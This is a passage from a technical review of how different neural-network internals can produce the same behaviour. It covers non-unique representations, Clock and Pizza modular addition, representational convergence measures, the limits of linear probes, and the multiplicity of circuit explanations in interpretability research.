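where Σ_xx contains the average products of inputs with inputs over the training data, and Σ_yx those of targets with inputs.

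This condition restricts only the product W₂W₁. As in Anderson's argument about mental images, we can multiply W₁ by any invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse without changing any output. The hidden layer can also respond to aspects of the input that are irrelevant to the target, as long as the head cancels them.

Braun and colleagues distinguish four kinds of solution. In the table, "size" means the sum of squared entries, and "similarity pattern" means the products h(x)·h(x′) for all pairs of training inputs.

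| Kind of solution | What it minimises besides the training error | Similarity pattern |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the product W₂W₁ | Nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |

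The general solutions include all the others, and every minimum weight-norm solution is also a least-squares solution. A minimum representation-norm solution need not be a least-squares solution, because it can respond in any way to input directions that never occur in training.

To show how free the first two kinds are, Braun and colleagues trained a network on 16 items in a hierarchy. Each item's input was a list of random numbers, and its target was a list of 31 yes-or-no facts (a pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable). The network had 16 hidden units, so its activations for all the items form a 16-by-16 grid. They found weights that solve the task and make this grid look like an elephant. The similarity pattern was then highly structured but unrelated to the hierarchy.

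Solutions of the two minimum-norm kinds that fix the pattern can differ only by a rotation or reflection of all the hidden vectors, which leaves every product h(x)·h(x′) unchanged. Individual activations still look random, but in the minimum representation-norm solutions, items closer in the hierarchy have more similar representations. In the minimum weight-norm solutions, the pattern also depends on how similar the inputs are.

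### What noise selects

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs shows why some solutions are more robust than others. Suppose it must reproduce the items (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any two hidden vectors that point along different lines work, because the head can invert W₁. The table gives the average squared output error after adding independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 either to each input value or to each weight.

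| Hidden vectors of the two items | Cosine between them | Error from input noise | Error from weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.076 |

Input noise passes through the product W₂W₁, which is the same in all three networks. Weight noise affects each layer separately. The third network needs larger head weights to separate two similar hidden vectors, and these weights amplify any error in the first layer.

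Braun and colleagues prove this in general. The expected loss from input noise depends only on the size of W₂W₁, so the least-squares solutions minimise it, including those with arbitrary similarity patterns. Choosing the solutions with the lowest error on a second data set also restricts only the product, so good generalisation doesn't determine the similarity pattern either. The expected loss from weight noise grows with the size of the hidden activations and of W₂, and only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise it. They suggest that pressure towards robustness to weight noise, for instance from penalties on large weights, could explain why brains and artificial networks often have similar representations. They describe this as a bias of learning rather than a general principle.

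### Elephants in a digit classifier

They then tested whether nonlinear networks have the same freedom. They trained a network with 1,024 ReLU units to classify handwritten digits from the 50,000 training images of MNIST. Starting from this network, they used optimisation to change the activations for 1,024 of the images until the grid of activations, 1,024 units by 1,024 images, resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted class stayed the same for every training image, but the logits could change.

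In a stricter test, they altered networks from eight random starting points in four ways that preserve every output on the training data:

- rescaling units' incoming weights and compensating in their outgoing weights
- adding units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0
- duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights
- changing the input weights in directions that never occur in the training images.

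None of these changes raised the test error when there was almost no noise. With input noise, only the last change raised it, because the noise activated weights that the training images never activate. With weight noise, that change made no difference, but the other three made the test error rise faster than in the original network. Duplicating units had a smaller effect than the other two changes because the errors in the copies partly averaged out. The outputs on clean data therefore did not show how differently the networks would respond to weight noise.

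### Two ways to add on a clock face

Braun and colleagues deliberately constructed their alternatives, but ordinary training may also produce different computations for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59, where sums start again at 0 after 58. Each possible answer is a class with its own logit.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. This requires multiplying coordinates of the two points. A transformer can do that with attention, the mechanism that determines how much each position in the input draws on the others.

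The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the line identifies the answer. For example, the midpoints for 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 both lie on the line at 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer. ReLU units can double this angle because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t.

With numbers spaced at an angle w, the logits for answer c are approximately

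Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Clock and Pizza logits are both largest at the right answer, but the Pizza logit also depends on how far apart a and b are. On the 12-hour clock, Clock gives the right answer a logit of 1 for both 0 + 1 and 10 + 3, while Pizza gives 0.97 and 0.26. If the numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, their midpoint is the centre of the clock, so Pizza can't determine the answer. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8 per cent accuracy and three gave 91.4 per cent.

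Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine between a logit's gradients with respect to the two inputs, a and b. It was 99.37 per cent in a network with constant attention, which they identified as Pizza, and 33.36 per cent in one with learned attention, which they identified as Clock. Distance irrelevance is near 0 if a − b determines the correct answer's logit and near 1 if a − b has little effect on that logit. It was 0.17 in the Pizza network and 0.85 in the Clock network.

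In networks that mixed constant and learned attention, the measures shifted from Pizza values to Clock values as the share of learned attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Many networks fitted neither description. Among one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy, only 34.31 per cent arranged the numbers in circles by the paper's criterion.

A perfect Clock network and a perfect Pizza network make the same decisions, but their exact probabilities distinguish them because the gaps between the logits for different answers are not the same in the two networks. The pair therefore shows that different mechanisms can produce the same decisions, but not that these two can produce the same probabilities.

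### One scheme or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow one general plan. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each circle in a network narrows the answer to numbers that are neighbours on that circle, and a few circles together identify one answer. McCracken and colleagues compare Clock and Pizza to two implementations of the same search algorithm that store their data differently.

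Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the Clock computation doesn't occur naturally. They model the input to each unit in the first hidden layer, before the ReLU, as

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′),

where θ_a and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers and φ and φ′ are constants of the unit. If φ = φ′ in every unit, this equals

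(cos θ_a + cos θ_b)·cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b)·sin φ.

The layer then receives only the sum of the two points, which is twice the midpoint that Pizza uses. These sums fill a disc. If φ and φ′ vary independently, the layer receives both points separately, and the possible pairs form a torus. Adding the two points turns the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a simplified version of the same structure. The layer does not receive the angle sum that Clock requires in either case.

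They tested this on networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the supposed Clock network, two directions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in a group of first-layer units with the same frequency, and the points formed a disc. They also recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most across 703 trained networks. The distributions for constant and learned attention showed a small but statistically significant difference of 0.0237, on a scale where 0 means identical.

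This is strong evidence about the first hidden layer, but it doesn't explain why the logits of the two published networks behave so differently. The remaining 1 per cent of the variance could contain the angle sum, which could still affect the logits if later weights amplify it. One test would be to remove everything outside the disc from the Clock network's first layer, then recompute the logits and both of Zhong's measures. If they barely changed, this layer would not be using the angle sum, and the difference between the networks would have to come from elsewhere. If the measures moved to their Pizza values, the difference would depend on the part that was removed.

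In a related test, McCracken and colleagues replaced units with fitted sine waves, which usually preserved accuracy. But accuracy depends only on decisions, and Clock and Pizza make the same decisions, so a test has to compare logits to tell them apart.

The dispute is partly about how coarse a description should be. Clock and Pizza are similar compared with a network that has memorised every sum. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) calculates a local rank, roughly the number of independent ways small parameter changes can alter the output. For addition modulo 11, this rank is 1,210 for a lookup table, which has 10 free numbers for each of its 121 pairs, and 10 for a single rule that uses the same 10 numbers for every pair.

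### What similarity measures ignore

Evidence also suggests that separately trained networks often have similar representations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if some process images and others text. They suggested that the networks approach a shared statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that there is no consensus on what the networks converge to and that different measures give inconsistent results.

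| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity | How well a linear map predicts one representation from the other | Mixing and rescaling of features, and extra information in the predicting network |
| Canonical correlation analysis | The most strongly correlated weighted sums of features | Mixing and rescaling of features |
| Representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment (CKA) | Similarities between all pairs of inputs | Rotation and overall scale |
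| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are closest to each input | Exact distances and the arrangement of distant groups |
| Model stitching | Whether the later layers of one network work with the early layers of another through a trained connection | Anything the later layers don't need |

The choice of similarity measure can change how similar two networks appear. Suppose two networks, each with a single feature, process two photographs each of cats, dogs and trucks. The first gives the cats 0 and 1, the dogs 10 and 11, and the trucks 20 and 21. The second swaps the values for cats and dogs. Every photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so neighbour overlap is 100 per cent. But linear CKA, which for a single feature is the squared correlation, is 0.25.

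Braun and colleagues also found that similar representations can be weak evidence that networks compute the same function. They randomly varied the weights of linear networks among solutions of one type and compared the representations along the way. Linear predictivity was only slightly higher on average between networks that computed the same function than between networks that computed different ones. The type of solution mattered more, and representational similarity analysis gave stable results only for the minimum-norm solutions that fix the similarity pattern.

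### Convergence after correcting for chance

Large networks can look similar by chance. If two networks have at least as many features as there are test images, a linear map fitted to those images can usually predict one representation perfectly from the other, even if both consist of random numbers. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so larger networks have more chances of a high score.

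Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the pairing of inputs between the two networks and using the resulting scores as a baseline. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises their results: the correction largely removed the growth of CKA and similar measures with model size, while overlap between nearest neighbours still grew. The networks became more alike in which inputs they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes these findings as a warning that some of the reported alignment may be spurious correlation.

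Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the highest score over all layers can itself remove the growth in CKA. They conclude that whether the overall geometry converges is still an open question. They also point out that the original hypothesis is that representations agree fully, whereas the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest criteria.

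Similarity may also come from the architecture rather than from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. CKA was 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. A score of 0.6 is therefore not evidence by itself that training made two models more alike. The trained models may still have learned something in common, because training can replace similarity inherited from the architecture with a smaller amount of learned similarity. They were most alike in the layers that process the input, before the model selects an answer.

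### What the learning rule selects

Even perfect convergence wouldn't show that outputs determine the representation, because training may favour one of several representations that fit the same outputs. The representation could then be predicted from the training procedure, but not from the outputs alone.

In modular addition, for example, a theory called neural collapse predicts that the head's weight vectors for P possible answers should spread out over P − 1 dimensions, but *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that studies regularly find them on a two-dimensional circle. Only a small share of the networks in Zhong's experiments were circular, which suggests that this tendency depends on the details of training.

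In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) changed such a detail directly. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 256 units to add modulo 31. With a standard optimiser, Adam, some units received much smaller gradients than others, and weight decay then shrank the outgoing weights of the units with small gradients. In a second version, they rescaled the gradients of all units in the first hidden layer to equal length, without changing their directions. Both versions used the same data and starting weights.

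They estimated how many units a network effectively uses by

(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²,

where aⱼ is the length of unit j's outgoing weight vector. This is 256 if all units have equally long vectors and 1 if only one vector is nonzero. It averaged 154 with the standard method and 254 with equalised gradients. Both versions used the same circular method of addition.

Rescaling a ReLU unit can change aⱼ without changing what the network computes, so this count alone would be weak evidence. Sager and colleagues also weighted each aⱼ by the unit's average activation, which removes the effect of rescaling. On this measure, the effective share of units rose from 34 to 81 per cent. They also removed units one at a time and measured the effect on the correct answer's logit. On that measure, the share rose from 42 to 80 per cent.

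The two versions didn't compute exactly the same function, since test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent. But switching the learning rule after a network had learned to add also redistributed its outgoing weights, while test accuracy stayed above 95 per cent. The number of units in use varied little between random starting points, so the learning rule predicts it fairly well.

This internal difference affects how the networks respond to modification. When Sager and colleagues deleted units at random, networks that spread the computation over more units kept more of their accuracy. Networks that concentrated it in fewer units learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using units that had been nearly unused before.

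## Studies of model internals: probes and circuits that fit the same behaviour

An observer who can record activations knows h(x) for every input they try. This answers some questions that the outputs can't, such as whether a photograph and its mirror image have the same representation. But researchers still have to work out what the 512 numbers in h(x) stand for and which of them the network uses. They often accept an answer because it reproduces the right decisions, even though several incompatible answers can do so.

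### One concept, many probe directions

Researchers train a linear probe on examples labelled with some concept, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The probe computes a score, w·h(x) + b, from the network's activations h(x). The weight vector w defines a direction in activation space, but this may not be the direction the network itself uses for the concept.

With few examples, the data can't determine the probe's direction. If a probe is trained on 200 examples with 512 activations each, at least 312 independent directions are perpendicular to all 200 activation vectors. Adding any of them to w leaves every score on these examples unchanged. More data rules out such changes only if the activations vary in every direction. If two activations are always equal, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same score on every input, even if later layers use only one of the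 activations.

A probe's weights can also be misleading when the data determine them completely. Let y be 1 for sentences with the concept and −1 for an equal number without it, and suppose that two activations are

h₁ = y + n + e and h₂ = n,

where n and e are independent, normally distributed noise with variances 1 and 0.25. Only h₁ depends on the concept. But the best linear probe also uses h₂, because subtracting it removes the noise n.

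| Direction | Resulting score | Accuracy at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the difference between the class means | y + n + e | 81.4% |
| (1, −1), the best linear probe | y + e | 97.7% |

Reading the weights as a description of the network would suggest that h₂ encodes the opposite of the concept, although h₂ alone contains no information about it. In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues drew attention to this problem in the analysis of brain recordings. They distinguished between the weights, which extract a signal, and the pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. As *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains, multiplying w by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the pattern, up to scale. In the example, the matrix has rows (2.25, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1.25, 0), so the pattern has no h₂ component.

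A probe trained by logistic regression can point in a different direction from the difference between class means for the same reason. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression optimises classification over all the training activations, so it may find a direction that separates the classes better than the difference between their means does.

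### Decodable and used information

Neither the weights nor the pattern shows whether later layers use the concept. An appended quantity that the head doesn't use is perfectly decodable but has no effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that decodable information can also go unused in practice. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found that language models encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require, and Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect how much the information matters to the model's behaviour. Neuroscientists can likewise decode the category of an object a person sees from many parts of the visual system, but only some of these parts predict how the person categorises it.

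Researchers can check whether a network uses a direction by changing the activations along it and observing the output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a probe intervention-faithful to the extent that shifting the probed quantity by some amount changes the output as a true change of that amount would. According to its subtitle, probes without a weight penalty favour features that fail this test.

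For example, suppose a quantity z has variance 1, one activation is z plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another is 0.01z without noise. A least-squares probe for z gives the two activations weights of 0 and 100, because the second determines z exactly. Adding a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights changes the weights to 0.98 and 0.02. If the later layers use the first activation and ignore the second, only moving the activations along the penalised probe's direction changes the output. The penalty favours large activations whether or not the network uses them, so it wouldn't help if the later layers amplified the second activation.

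In language models, a direction's probe coefficient can differ greatly from the effect of changing the activations along that direction. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) studies directions found by sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. It compares each direction's probe coefficient with the effect of pushing the activations one unit along the direction. For the directions that passed its selection procedure, the effect was only a few per cent of the coefficient. The change implied by a probe could even have the wrong sign. Much of the difference came from other quantities that vary with the direction and also predict the answer.

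A strong enough push in almost any direction changes a model's output. To compare directions fairly, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* sets the strength of each push so that all of them change the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same average KL divergence. The paper acknowledges that two pushes that disturb neutral text equally may still disturb the task itself by different amounts.

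In the example with h₁ and h₂, the better direction for steering depends on the later layers. If they compute h₁ − h₂, a push of length 1 changes the result by 1.41 along the probe's direction and by 1 along the difference of means. If they use only h₁, the changes are 0.71 and 1, respectively. We couldn't determine which case applies even if we knew exactly how the activations vary.

### When a large effect says little

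Interventions can also be hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues note that temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, but permanently destroying it causes only a passing deficit. Suddenly silencing the region seems to disturb others that depend on it. In language models, later components can partly compensate when researchers disable an attention head, so a small effect doesn't prove that the head is unimportant.

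A large effect doesn't prove that a component carries relevant information either. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. For each question, he selected 12 neurons, mainly by how much setting them to 0 lowered the margin (the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's). Setting all 12 to 0 lowered the margin by 27 per cent, while setting 12 random neurons to 0 had almost no effect. The effects of the selected neurons were almost perfectly additive and carried over to rephrased questions.

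But when Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so the model needed them but showed no sign of using them to tell countries apart. The comparison with random neurons couldn't reveal this, because it tests whether the chosen neurons matter, rather than what information they carry.

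### Three readings of one small network

A more ambitious way to explain a network's behaviour is to identify a circuit, a subset of components and connections thought to produce that behaviour, and describe what each part computes. In a network small enough to check by hand, we can see how several such explanations can fit the same behaviour.

A network takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and has to compute their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its first layer computes 2a + b and a + 2b. The later layers add these two activations and divide by 3 to get u, then output u if u is at most 1 and 2 − u otherwise. This last step takes two ReLU units. The decision threshold is 1/2.

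| a, b | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

To describe a unit as a logic gate, we have to choose a threshold on its activation. With a threshold of 0.5, the first unit computes "a or b". At 1.5 it computes "a", and at 2.5 "a and b". The second unit offers the same choices with b in place of a. Three combinations contain enough information to determine the answer:

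- the first unit computes "a or b" and the second "a and b"
- the first computes "a and b" and the second "a or b"
- the two units just pass on a and b, and later layers compute the gates.

All three readings are consistent with every activation and decision in the table. Swapping activations between inputs is a stricter test. Suppose the input is (0, 0) but we set the first unit to 1, its value for (0, 1). Then u is 1/3 and the decision is 0. Under the first reading, "a or b" should now be true and "a and b" false, so the decision should be 1. The other two readings also give a wrong prediction for some swap. Interventions can therefore rule out explanations that ordinary activations can't, but more than one explanation may still fit the results.

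### Counting every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to enumerate the possible explanations. They tested two strategies that researchers use on larger networks.

The first, "where-then-what", starts by looking for circuits. Méloux and colleagues removed everything outside a candidate circuit and checked whether the circuit alone made the right decision on all the validation data. They then searched layer by layer for ways to read the circuit's neurons as logic gates, as in the example above. A reading passes if each gate's value follows from the values of the gates before it.

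The second strategy, "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm, such as "compute a or b, compute a and b, then combine them". The researcher looks for neurons whose activations could represent the algorithm's intermediate values, then swaps these activations between inputs. An explanation passes if the network's output after every swap matches the algorithm's prediction, which gives it an interchange score of 1.

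For one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, 85 circuits made every decision correctly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The second strategy was to start with an algorithm that computes XOR and map it onto the neurons. Testing only two of the many such algorithms produced 159 mappings with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm.

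As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no valid explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one valid mapping under the second strategy, and none had exactly one reading under the first. The true numbers are higher, because the search left out circuits that included most of the network.

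Such large numbers make the disagreement look somewhat greater than it is, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. The test for circuits is also weak. It compares only decisions, and only on slightly noisy versions of four inputs, so two circuits that produce different scores can both pass. The results for the second strategy are more worrying because its explanations also passed every intervention.

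Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped being significant beyond four gates. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* followed up on these experiments and also found a larger number of equivalent circuits in networks with wider hidden layers and for simpler tasks. Training methods that encourage sparse networks correlated only weakly with circuit uniqueness.

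Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209. Each of these circuits, combined with the unchanged earlier layers, gives a circuit for the whole network.

### Neurons as voters

Nobody can enumerate all the circuits of a language model, so Yavuz's second study enumerated all 4,096 subsets of neurons within groups of 12. The company Goodfire had reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how many neurons must be removed to cause such a change, and whether removing different ones could also cause it.

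Yavuz used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. A model has to identify Simba, the intermediate answer, before it can name Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their values from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The model then preferred the intermediate answer in 10 of 11 cases for both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and in 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

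The full group was rarely necessary. For the question about Scar, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce the change for 3 of the 10 changed answers in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

The weighted voting from the beginning of the report helps explain this. The neurons are voters, their effects are weights, and the quota is the model's original margin between the two answers. If the effects added up exactly and none were negative, two separate subsets could both reach the quota only if the whole group's effect was more than twice the margin, so separate subsets should be more common when the margin is smaller. Yavuz found them for 13 of 15 answers with a margin below 4 and for 4 of 13 with a larger margin, though he chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.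 The neurons' measured effects added up only approximately.

Groups selected for one question typically lowered the margin by 1.5 to 1.9 times its size on that question, but by only 0.1 to 0.2 times on others. Part of the effect was simple disruption, because activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin by most of its size. The study is small, and its subsets are alternatives only within the 12 neurons Yavuz selected.

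### Different circuits for the same copying task

Researchers have also found very different circuits that perform the same task. A common test is indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two circuits that both perform this task with perfect accuracy and share only 4.1 per cent of their combined connections. The paper argues that much of the literature assumes that a task has a unique or nearly unique mechanism without testing that assumption.

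In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined whether such differences mean that a model computes in different ways. They used five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, or from a control mixture. For each model and condition, they extracted three circuits, 75 in total, with ACDC, an algorithm that removes a connection if disabling it barely changes the output probabilities.

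In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5 per cent of their combined connections, compared with 36.6 per cent for two circuits from different bands. The difference was statistically reliable, so a researcher who compared only structure might conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for rare and common words.

To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. In all but the smallest model, connections that appeared in at least three conditions recovered almost the full accuracy of the circuits. Swapping internal activations between prompts from different bands worked as well as swapping them within a band. Circuits extracted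 from different samples of the same band also varied widely but performed about equally well on each other's test data.

The test can detect real differences. Small transformers were trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. In six models, disabling different groups of components confirmed that the rules used separate routes. In those models, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

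The circuits for the copying task weren't fully interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on more common words, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because circuits for rarer words contained more connections. In a similar experiment on matching verbs to subjects, connections specific to one band again helped on the others, but the asymmetry between rarer and more common bands reversed in four of the five models.

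How researchers isolate a circuit also affects its measured accuracy. Many studies keep all of every selected component's outgoing connections, including those the algorithm rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the measured accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore seem to reproduce a behaviour because of connections that the explanation leaves out.

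### Are the alternatives interchangeable?

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reaches the opposite conclusion about circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. He varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including how to search for a circuit, how to disable connections and how to measure success, using only options from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers dominate and whether the circuit is small or widely distributed, like one a company might file under the European Union's AI Act.

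Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement, and 73.2 per cent of pairs of these combinations gave different statements. The most common statement, produced by 41.1 per cent of them, attributed the behaviour to a widely distributed circuit dominated by early layers. The second most common, produced by 28.5 per cent, described a small circuit dominated by late layers. Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, the rate of disagreement fell to 27.1 per cent.

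The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of its connections. To check whether the circuits still did the same thing, Mahale compared which examples each got right. On average, two circuits agreed on 60.3 per cent of examples, but most of that agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable and that the objection from Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore fails.

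This conclusion is too strong, because many of his circuits don't perform the task well. Their accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent depending on size, and a third of them had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. A circuit that is wrong about half the time isn't a rival explanation of how the model gets the right answer. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections yielded the same statement, but this doesn't show that they share a mechanism, since random circuits of that size also yielded a single statement.

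Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly compare circuits' average accuracy, while Mahale asks whether circuits make the same mistakes. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples in the four larger models. But these circuits' average accuracy on their own bands was 88 to 96 per cent, depending on the model. Two circuits with 88 per cent accuracy would agree on 79 per cent of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated, and two with 96 per cent would agree on 92 per cent. The Pythia circuits might therefore have a low kappa too.

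Unrelated mistakes don't prove that the mechanisms differ. A circuit may fail on an example that the full model gets right because the analyst disabled connections it needed, so two incomplete versions of the same mechanism can fail on different examples. To resolve the dispute, researchers could calculate kappa for the Pythia circuits and repeat the transfer and swapping tests on the GPT-2 circuits that perform the task well.

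### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation of a network needn't be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets engineers control it. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, start from different quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

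Whether an intervention needs to reveal a network's normal mechanism depends on its purpose. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that changing activations can switch on pathways that are normally dormant, so that a successful intervention gives a false picture of the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that explanations found this way still allow prediction and control. These points can both be true, because an engineer who only wants to change an answer can use a pathway that the network normally doesn't.

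Other uses require more than one working explanation. In Yavuz's experiments, switching the answer from "Scar" to "Simba" takes only one sufficient subset, but someone who wants to make sure a network can no longer do something has to find every route to it, because disabling one may leave another intact. Auditors have a similar problem, since they can't check a company's explanation by repeating the analysis if another defensible analysis gives a contradictory result.

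Researchers can apply stricter tests to reduce the number of explanations that fit. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, who also doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than a completely different one. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify every component it leaves out. In identifiability terms, these requirements add to what the observer has to match.

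Researchers can also train networks with constraints, such as smoothness, that allow fewer internal structures, as Srinivas proposes in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*. He notes that gradients become less arbitrary in smoother networks, but leaves open which constraints would make features less arbitrary. The weak correlation between sparsity and uniqueness in small networks suggests that the choice of constraint matters.

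### One mechanism described twice

Different circuits may also be different descriptions of one mechanism, in which case counting circuits overstates how many mechanisms fit the same behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Its method tests whether two networks have equivalent explanations without first identifying those explanations.

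It first produces variants of each network by changing only components that don't seem to contribute to the behaviour. It then checks whether the first network's representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the second network, and repeats the comparison with the roles reversed. If the two networks work in the same way, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time. The resulting measure, congruity, is 1 if the variant is closer half the time and 0 if it is always closer.

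Sun and Toneva first applied this to networks whose workings they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. For each program they built 100 transformers, each at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between transformers that ran the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The measure can therefore detect when two mechanisms are partly alike, which would also help in the dispute over whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm or two.

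They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies and suggests that an analysis of a small Pythia model could also explain a larger one.

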